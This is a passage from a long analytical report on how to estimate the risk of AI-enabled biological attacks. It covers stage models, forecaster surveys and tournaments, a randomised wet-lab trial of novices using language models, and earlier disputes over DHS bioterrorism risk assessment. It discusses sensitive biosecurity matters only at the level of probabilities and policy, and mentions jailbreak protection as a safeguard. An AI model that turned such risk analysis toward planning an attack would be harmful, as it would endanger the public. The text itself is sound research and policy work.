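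Righetti's central rate of 0.03 is about the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1. The geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.0025 is 0.005, a sixth of his rate. If he had divided the rates for all three groups by six, the baseline would be about 0.025% and the risk with AI about 0.19%, both barely inside his published intervals.

Righetti could still defend the higher rate, because the public record of plots is incomplete. The survey answers were also far higher than his figure, although a few were so high that he suspects the respondents misread the question. But these reasons only help him choose a number within a very wide range, and more public research is unlikely to narrow that range much. He expects this input to be harder to improve than the others, and suggests that governments with access to intelligence may do better.

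### Agreement among the reviewers

Between March and April 2025, six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. Their median estimate of the baseline was 0.1% a year (interval 0.01% to 1%), rising to 0.6% with AI (interval 0.1% to 3.3%). They estimated 2,000 deaths a year at baseline and 8,000 with AI. Righetti concludes that their medians and intervals mostly match his, though some of their outputs are a little lower.

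They read a draft containing his evidence and reasoning before giving their main estimates. They used his six inputs and could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's results. People who work from the same material tend to make the same mistakes. If eleven estimates are equally reliable and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces error about as much as averaging two independent estimates (11 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8). Nobody has measured the correlation here, but it is unlikely to be small because they shared a draft.

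The review is still useful as a check on the reasoning. Righetti deliberately chose specialists who had published differing views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters, whose views he did not know beforehand. Reviewers could reject the model's output and give a different final answer, and several did. The medians matched closely, but some reviewers gave 90% intervals that did not overlap with those of others. The specialists also thought that AI would make less difference than Righetti did. Their median probability rose threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while his rose sevenfold, and one of them did not expect AI to solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all.

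An earlier survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, who had not seen Righetti's estimates, provides somewhat more independent support. Their answers to the closest comparable question were about 0.3% a year, rising to about 2%, though that question also covered laboratory accidents. Righetti says he did not know the 0.3% figure when he made his estimate. But he used the survey's answers on laboratory ability and attempts as evidence for his inputs, and all five superforecasters who reviewed his model had taken part in the survey.

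### The case that the links are untested

Sceptics have criticised the assumptions behind such models more directly. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked whether public evidence supported the claim that AI increases biological risk. They found the research "nascent, often speculative in nature", and concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. Their co-author Sayash Kapoor also co-wrote the original critique of extinction estimates.

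Their review covered four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack. One had students use chatbots for this but had no comparison group using only the internet. The other three included such a group. RAND, a research organization, tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported a minor uplift but didn't publish enough detail to judge it. The contractor Gryphon Scientific took part in all three.

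Even a clear result would have applied only to the planning stage. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study linking better access to information to success at any later step. They recommended analysing every step of an attack, and testing models on the specific steps where AI might matter.

The four studies are weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because small studies often fail to detect effects that would matter. If the true success rates were 1% without AI and 11% with it, the increase in Righetti's scenario, a trial with 50 people in each group would miss the difference roughly half the time using a conventional significance test. The studies also tested early models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so their results are limited evidence about later ones.

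Later reviews took the risk somewhat more seriously. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that evidence of risk had grown since May 2024, as language models improved substantially on tests of relevant expertise. But the real-world impact remained unclear, partly because much of the evidence is secret and some of the decisive experiments are forbidden. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeated the conclusion that models available in late 2024 added no meaningful risk beyond existing sources of information. It warned that biology benchmarks often miss real-world complexities, so a model with a top score may still be of little help in a laboratory.

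Righetti's model provides the analysis of the whole chain that Peppin and colleagues asked for, but not the missing experiments. Where they found no evidence linking one stage to the next, Righetti uses a judgement-based estimate with an uncertainty interval. The objection that nobody has tested the numbers therefore still applies to the estimates of laboratory ability, attempts and spread.

### Where the width of the interval comes from

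Multiplying uncertain numbers produces a more uncertain number. Suppose a model has six inputs, and the upper end of each 90% interval is ten times the lower end. If all six inputs reached their lowest or highest values together, the product would span a factor of a million. If the inputs are independent, the range is much narrower, because high values of some usually offset low values of others. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold range has a width of 1, and the combined width of independent ranges is the square root of the sum of their squared widths. Six of them give a width of √6, or about 2.45, and 10 to the power of 2.45 is about 280. Righetti's interval for baseline deaths, 146 to 35,000, spans a factor of 240.

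His real inputs differ much more than this in how uncertain they are. For biology PhDs, the interval for attempts spans a factor of 100, while the interval for practical success spans a factor of 2.5. Combining all the inputs except deaths gives a range of about 360-fold for this group's annual chance of an epidemic. Knowing exactly how many biology PhDs there are would narrow that range to about 220-fold, whereas cutting the range for attempts from a hundredfold to tenfold would narrow it to 75-fold. Better statistics on the best-supported inputs would therefore reduce the overall uncertainty only a little.

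The 280-fold figure also assumes that the inputs are unrelated. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.2, the range would be about 2,900-fold. Some correlation is likely, because people who find an attack easier may be more willing to try one. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only laboratory ability among science graduates rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

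A wide interval also affects which central figure a government should use. When uncertain factors multiply together, the result tends to follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. The tail pulls the mean above the median, and the gap grows as the interval widens. For a lognormal distribution whose 90% interval spans a factor of 240, the mean is about four times the median. Righetti's median of 2,000 deaths would then correspond to a mean of about 8,000, and the 14,000 in the AI scenario to more than 50,000. Someone weighing the cost of a safeguard against the deaths it would prevent needs the mean, because it includes very large death tolls in proportion to their size and probability. But the mean depends heavily on the most extreme outcomes, for which there is the least evidence.

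### Levels and ratios

Although the estimates with and without AI are both very uncertain, the ratio between them can be more reliable. If there were only one group of attackers, the ratio would be:

Risk with AI ÷ baseline risk = (laboratory ability with AI × attempts with AI) ÷ (baseline laboratory ability × baseline attempts)

The other inputs are the same in both estimates, so they cancel out of the ratio between them. If the chance of spread were 5% instead of 20%, both estimates would fall to a quarter, and AI would still raise the risk sevenfold. Correcting the apparent slip over presidential assassinations in every group would divide both estimates by six and also leave the ratio unchanged. A reader who distrusts the 0.15% figure might therefore still accept that AI of this kind would multiply the risk several times.

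The inputs that AI changes do not cancel out, and the sizes of most of those changes are judgements. If the ten-point gain for science graduates were the only change, the risk would triple. Righetti reaches a sevenfold increase by also assuming that AI doubles the laboratory ability of biology PhDs, greatly increases that of people without science degrees, and doubles the rate of attempts among everyone except the PhDs. These are reasonable guesses, but the trial in his scenario would not test any of them.

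Errors cancel even less when the estimate includes several groups. Biology PhDs account for most of the baseline risk and science graduates for most of the risk with AI, so an error about one group changes the ratio. If PhDs made attempts at the same rate as graduates, the baseline would fall by two-thirds but the risk with AI would fall only from 1.1% to 0.9%, raising the ratio from 7 to 19. In this case, the error affects the risk with AI less than it affects the ratio. In another scenario, Righetti supposes that AI also helps to discover new viruses. This raises both the chance of spread and the death toll, so neither cancels out of the ratio, and expected deaths increase about 26-fold, to 52,000 a year.

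A ratio alone also cannot justify a safeguard, because whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on how much risk it could prevent. That amount is the increase over the baseline risk, which equals the baseline multiplied by the ratio minus one. A sevenfold increase adds 0.9 percentage points to a baseline of 0.15%, but only 0.09 to a baseline of 0.015%. The amount a safeguard could prevent is therefore at least as uncertain as the baseline.

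### When the model itself is wrong

Righetti's 90% interval covers uncertainty about the inputs, on the assumption that the model is otherwise sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain what this leaves out. An analyst who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated its probability given that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then:

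P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They think a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. A study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

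Suppose Righetti's model has a 90% chance of being sound, and the annual risk is 1% if it is not. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.235%. This is about 1.6 times the model's own figure, compared with a thousandfold increase in the other example. Ord and colleagues stress that the correction matters most when the calculated probability is tiny, and 0.15% a year is not tiny by their standards.

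A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower. If the risk were zero whenever the model failed, the overall figure would be 0.135%. The error could be larger in the other direction, but fifty years without a deliberate epidemic make a constant annual rate above about 6% implausible. Using 6% instead of 1% in the formula gives 0.735%. So if a sound model would give 0.15%, and there is a one in ten chance that this model is worthless, the baseline risk is between about 0.14% and 0.74%. The historical record does not set a similar upper limit for a world with capable AI.

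Ord and colleagues argue that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and all three apply to Righetti's estimate. The theory that attempts arise at a steady rate per million people could be wrong, since terrorism comes in waves. The model could omit a route that matters, such as a small group whose members together have the skills that no individual has alone. Calculation errors are common even where lives are at stake, and Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply mistakes in about 1–2% of drug doses. Righetti's report contains a mislabelled row and a rate that appears to be 40 times too high, and neither affects the width of his published intervals.

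Model error can also lower the ratio. Suppose the risk is 1% a year if the model is wrong, with or without AI. The baseline is then 0.235% and the risk with AI about 1.0%, so AI raises the risk a little over fourfold instead of sevenfold.

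## Expert forecasts and how they have been tested

Modellers rely on people's judgement for several inputs to a misuse estimate, and some researchers skip the model and survey people for the final probability. One way to decide whether to trust these people is to check how accurate their past forecasts were on questions whose answers are now known.

### The persuasion tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence about forecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They estimated the chances of various catastrophes, wrote out their reasons and could earn money by persuading each other.

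The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. That gap is smaller than the disagreement among the AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor report in an essay for AI as Normal Technology that the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. A quarter of the superforecasters' answers were so low that they look like zero on the published graph.

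Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if the participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

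Other results suggest that the estimates depend on temperament and wording as well as evidence. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war too. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who knew more about the subject or were more used to probabilities, but the survey did not cover them.

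The self-selection of worried people that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect may also have affected the estimates. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If self-selection inflated the estimates, it probably did so mostly among the experts.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well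 partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor advise anyone who uses the extinction estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters', but the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts about AI progress.

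Short-term accuracy does not help in choosing between the 3% and the 0.38%, because the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. This supports the fifth step of the critique, that a good record on ordinary questions does not make a guess about extinction reliable.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the 2025 survey that Righetti drew on, which covered 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

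The institute then asked respondents to assume that AI had acquired various abilities. One condition was that a language model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Under that condition, the median expert estimate rose to 1.5%. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

Respondents also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the most capable models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and major economies required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase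 caused by AI. The forecast is encouraging but hard to check, because nobody will observe 2028 both with and without the safeguards.

The forecasts of when AI would acquire these abilities have already proved wrong. Most experts expected them between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent thought no model would match the top virologists until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which collected these forecasts, reports that its researchers tested current models and found that the models had already passed this threshold. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

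If the experts meant what they said, their estimate should now have been nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. Some months after o3 had passed the virology test, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put almost the same question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median was again 0.3%. This was a different panel, so nobody went back on an earlier answer, but its estimate did not show the fivefold increase that the first panel had expected once a model passed the test. Perhaps people give a fact more weight when they are asked to assume it in a survey than when they read it in the news.

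Forecasters in the later survey disagreed widely even though it asked about misuse instead of extinction, and the medians don't show this. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That is wider than the 48-fold range among AI experts on extinction, although the two figures cover different mixes of people and different periods.

### A randomised trial with novices

Parry and colleagues ran their survey because an experiment was about to produce a result against which forecasts could be checked. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to know whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

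The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless laboratory virus.

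Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 95% interval for the effect of language models runs from a loss of about nine percentage points to a gain of about seven, so even its upper end is below the ten-point gain in laboratory ability that defines Righetti's AI scenario.

The models did help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 69% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For those models and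 users, a large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains plausible.

The trial recorded only nine successes, so it could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier than a real attempt, but they were beginners using mid-2025 models after only four hours of training.

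The result is a reason for caution about benchmarks. The models available to the novices included o3, the one that had matched the top virologists. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the same test leading experts averaged 22%, recent models working alone 55–61%, and novices using models 28%. Novices evidently fail to get much of the information that a model can provide. Models help them more on other computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

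Two explanations for the trial's result lead to different expectations about later models. Laboratory work may depend on manual skills that text cannot teach, in which case better models would add little. Or the models may have given bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also ordered wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

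The 41% may overestimate hands-on skill, because people who chose badly might also have been worse at lab work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models' errors caused many of the failures, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those errors. They expect future trials to find a larger effect. No wet-lab trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. The September 2026 review still relied on the Active Site trial, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues treated trials with newer models as still to come.

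### How the forecasters did

Before anyone knew the results, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The table compares the forecasters' median answers with the rates the trial team had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
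| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. This ranking is suggestive at best, because the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Together, these results give little reason to exclude either group from a survey.

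The result is also uncertain because there were so few successes. A 95% interval for the true success rate is about 3–14% with the internet only and 2–13% with language models. The median forecast of 12% for the internet group is therefore compatible with the data, but the 27% forecast for the language-model group is not, and even the superforecasters' 16% looks too high. Forecasters mainly overestimated how much the models would help.

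In the earlier survey, forecasters expected models to pass the virology test years later than they did. Here they expected models to be more useful in the laboratory than they were. These errors are in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that forecasters always exaggerate the danger or the view that they are always complacent.

### Why the outbreak estimate barely moved

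Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

A sceptic could conclude from this that the forecasters were stubborn. They had expected the models to more than double the success rate, but after learning that the models made no measurable difference, nearly half did not change their estimate of the outbreak risk at all. The tournament's participants had been just as hard to persuade. If the sceptic is right, the 0.3% reflects a general attitude that no experiment is likely to change much.

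But the trial may have little bearing on outbreaks. It covered only beginners and only the laboratory work, which is one stage of an attack. The outbreak question also covered accidents and attacks by trained scientists or governments, and the likelihood of those hardly depends on whether a chatbot can teach a beginner cell culture. If a forecaster had attributed a third of the risk to AI-assisted beginners and dismissed that route entirely after the trial, her estimate would have fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%, as the median did.

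The other answers fit this second reading better, because they show that the forecasters did not ignore the evidence. The forecasters changed their estimates a great deal on questions close to the experiment. They had expected 27% of the language-model group to succeed in 2025, but now expected 7% to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. They also lowered their estimates of novices' ability to carry out a complete virus-building procedure by much more than they lowered the outbreak estimate.

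Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how different results in a 2026 trial would change their estimates. If 25% of the language-model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The forecasters therefore think such trials matter, though they expect a fivefold higher success rate in the laboratory to little more than double the risk of an outbreak.

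These forecasts are not fully consistent. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the language-model group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When told to assume that 25% would succeed, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%. Part of the gap may arise because the hypothetical trial had a lower success rate without AI, so the models made more of a difference. Forecasters may also have given the assumed result extra weight, as the first panel seems to have done with the virology test. Anyone using a conditional forecast to plan safeguards should allow for this possibility.

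Outbreak estimates also varied much less in the second survey. Some of the agreement may be imitation, since forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial result. Narayanan and Kapoor warned of this in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, arguing that forecasters anchor on published medians and that groupthink grows as evidence becomes scarcer.

### Can anyone detect exaggerated risks?

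Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare events, the error is "simply empirically undetectable". Their thought experiment has two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of a better score than G.

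Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.5%. If it does not happen, F scores about 0.005 more than G, for having been slightly more confident that it wouldn't. If it does happen, F scores 0.69 less. On average F gains 0.0015. Averaged over all true probabilities below 1%, the gain is about 0.0025 a question, and because only one question in a hundred is that unlikely, it is far smaller over the whole set. With ε for G's floor of 0.01:

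F's average advantage per question ≈ ε² ÷ 4 = 0.000025

Luck in each forecaster's score can obscure this tiny advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate the variance of a single score at about 0.1. The effect of luck on an average score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, N, so it falls to the size of the advantage when N is on the order of 1 ÷ ε⁴, or a hundred million. They leave out constant factors. Including them (the variance is 0.25, and luck affects F's and G's scores separately) raises the number of questions to about two billion.

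The result depends on an assumption that they state in passing, which is that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". It is like comparing two runners by their times on different courses. Most of the variation comes from the courses, and it takes a great many races to average it out. But tournaments usually put the same questions to everyone, and then most of the luck cancels. On every question with a true probability above 1%, F and G give the same answer and get the same score, however surprising the outcome. Only the questions below 1% can separate them, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε² ÷ 4. For a 95% chance that F is ahead:

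N ≈ 1.645² × (ε² ÷ 4) ÷ (ε² ÷ 4)² = 10.8 ÷ ε² ≈ 108,000

The number 1.645 is how many standard deviations from the mean leave 5% of a normal curve in one tail. About 1,080 of the 108,000 questions have a true probability below 1%, and an organizer who could identify them in advance could skip the rest. The same correction affects the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, even more.

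| Number of questions needed | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, different events | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, with constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |

The normal curve slightly underestimates the number of questions needed. Only about five of the 1,080 unlikely events would happen, and each would greatly worsen F's score, so the difference in scores is skewed. Treating the number that happen as a small random count raises the requirement under the logarithmic rule to about 140,000 questions, 1,400 of them below 1%. That is still less than a ten-thousandth of the two billion, and a forecasting site might reach it in some years.

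G also exaggerates only mildly, since G's 1% estimates are on average twice the true probability. Larger errors are easier to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in 10,000, probably none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of none happening. So the claim that exaggeration is undetectable is wrong for forecasters who give estimates of around 1% to much less likely events.

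Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for the events that worry them most, because a record of forecasts on ordinary rare events is less help in estimating a probability when that probability is very small. If a forecaster never goes below a certain probability, showing that this floor makes her forecasts too high takes a number of unlikely questions equal to about 14 divided by the floor. For a floor of one in a million, that is about 14 million questions, each about an event with a true chance below one in a million. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, a forecaster says 1% when the truth is one in a million, and 300 questions would expose her error. But they would not reveal whether the true chance was one in 10,000 or one in a million, because in either case almost always none of the 300 events would happen.

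Even 1,400 questions may be hard to assemble. The calculation treats them as independent, but questions about the same technology in the same year share causes, and a single surprise could settle dozens at once. The persuasion tournament had 172 questions on all subjects, and fewer than a quarter had resolved after three years. Skill at such questions may also not carry over to forecasting catastrophes. For misuse, an organizer can reduce this problem by choosing closely related questions, such as whether the police in a given country will charge anyone with making a biological toxin this year. No similar set of small, frequent cases exists for human extinction.

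### What can be scored within a few years

A misuse forecast contains several predictions, and some of them resolve much sooner than others.

| Part of the forecast | Can anyone score it within a few years? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| When a model will pass a given test | Yes | Most respondents were more than five years late on the virology test |
| How novices will do in a laboratory trial | Yes | One trial: median forecast 27%, result 5.2% |
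| Yearly numbers of plots, arrests and hoaxes | Yes, where records are good | A few tournament questions on bioweapons |
| Whether a forecaster inflates risks of around 1% | Possibly, with about 1,400 shared questions | None |
| Annual chance of a human-caused epidemic | No | No such epidemic in 2028 would leave 0.3% and 0.03% almost equally plausible |
| How much safeguards reduce that chance | No | Nobody can observe the same year with and without them |

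The parts of a forecast that can be scored concern what AI can do and how often people attempt small attacks. Both are inputs to a stage model, so a modeller can replace a poor forecast with a measurement, as the Active Site trial began to do for laboratory ability. Passing such tests would show that a forecaster understands the early stages of an attack, but she could still be wrong about how those stages combine into an epidemic.

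Other methods of elicitation also have this limit. Some modellers now use language models to simulate panels of experts, which is cheap and quick. Jackson and colleagues report that calibrating these panels against real outcomes is still an unsolved problem, and that there is no settled human answer to compare them with either, because human experts disagree. For human panels on biological attacks, where there is no incident record to check estimates against, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends calibration training and a structured way of recording disagreement.

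Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of the epidemic itself at 1% and another puts it at 0.005%. These figures bound the middle half of the forecasts in the survey by Parry and colleagues. Ten years without an epidemic would favour the lower figure by only about 1.1 to 1, while a single epidemic would favour the higher one by 200 to 1.

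## Earlier disputes over probabilities of terrorism and reactor accidents

The closest precedent for the dispute over AI misuse concerns biological terrorism without AI. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security estimated the risks of various biological attacks. A committee of outside scientists told the department to change its methods in the National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008).

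### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

A presidential directive required the department to assess biological threats every two years so the government could decide how to divide its biodefence spending. According to the National Research Council, the department finished its first assessment in January 2006 and published a report on it that October.

The department used probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. Analysts break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine them, much as in Righetti's stage model of an engineered epidemic. For bioterrorism, the department's analysts drew an event tree, a branching diagram in which every branch has a probability. Some branches were about technical matters or luck, such as whether the police would intercept the material, and others were about the attackers' decisions, such as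 which target and agent to choose. Specialists supplied probabilities for both kinds. If they thought a group had a 10% chance of choosing anthrax and a 50% chance of then choosing an indoor target, the combination would have a probability of 5%.

The National Research Council found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It also found the probability models needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the data could support. Its more basic objection was that the tree treated an attacker's decisions like the failure of a valve, even though a terrorist picks a target for a reason and may change his mind if someone starts guarding it. The Council advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected these faults.

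The committee recommended treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch the defences and pursue their own goals. Analysts would describe what the attackers want and know, then work out what they would probably do. The probability that attackers choose anthrax would then be an output of the analysis instead of an input. Outside experts gave the committee several methods for doing this, including decision trees and game theory.

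The Department of Homeland Security (2008) wrote a technical response to the draft review it had received that January. When the final review came out in September, the department promised to incorporate all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in its future assessments, which left it to decide which ones qualified. The central objection evidently persisted three years later, when Brown and Cox (2011) complained in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the department was still asking experts to guess attack probabilities instead of modelling how attackers decide.

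### Attackers who do their own research

Gerald Brown, of the Naval Postgraduate School, and the risk analyst Tony Cox criticized a formula that defines risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences. Their simplest objection is that publishing the estimates can make them wrong. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker might avoid the top two because the government will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He would then choose the third, and the top two would have a probability of zero. Another attacker might pick whichever attack the government ranks as most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would predict his choice just as well.

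Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender has the resources either to protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or to protect partly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

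A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he switches to A, which works 30% of the time. The table gives the expected deaths in each case.

| Defence | Attacker cannot research B | Attacker can research B |
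|---|---|---|
| Protect heavily against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Protect partly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, even though the 30% and 60% figures are correct throughout. The specialists have judged correctly how hard the attacks are, but they have left out the attacker's chance to learn more before choosing.

One could repair this example by adding the probability that the attacker could research B. If the defender put it above 62.5%, protecting against both plans would give fewer expected deaths. Brown and Cox doubt that a defender can usually know such a figure. They recommend robust optimization, which means listing what the attacker might know and choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. Here that is partial protection against both plans, because its worst case is 144,000 deaths rather than 180,000.

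They add a case in which the attacker can research both plans first, and attacks only if one of them will work. The chance of an attempted attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attempt now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack before any defences rises from 60% to 72%. They call this case the lowest risk to the defender, which is true only if risk means the chance of an attempt. If AI helped would-be attackers judge their own plans, fewer attempts would not necessarily mean less harm.

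Past data can mislead a defender in a similar way. Brown and Cox imagine a record of two kinds of attack by two groups.

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B, and A looks easier overall only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who saw only the totals would protect against A. If those defences pushed everyone towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double. The record of biological attacks has the same weakness, since it mixes a few trained scientists with many amateurs.

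### The defence of probabilistic analysis

Barry Ezell and colleagues had defended the method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), the article that Brown and Cox were answering. They called expected losses "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk, a starting point rather than a basis for the final decision. They also assumed that every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and so thought that analysts should revise the probability of an attack when new information arrives, just as they would the probability of a flood.

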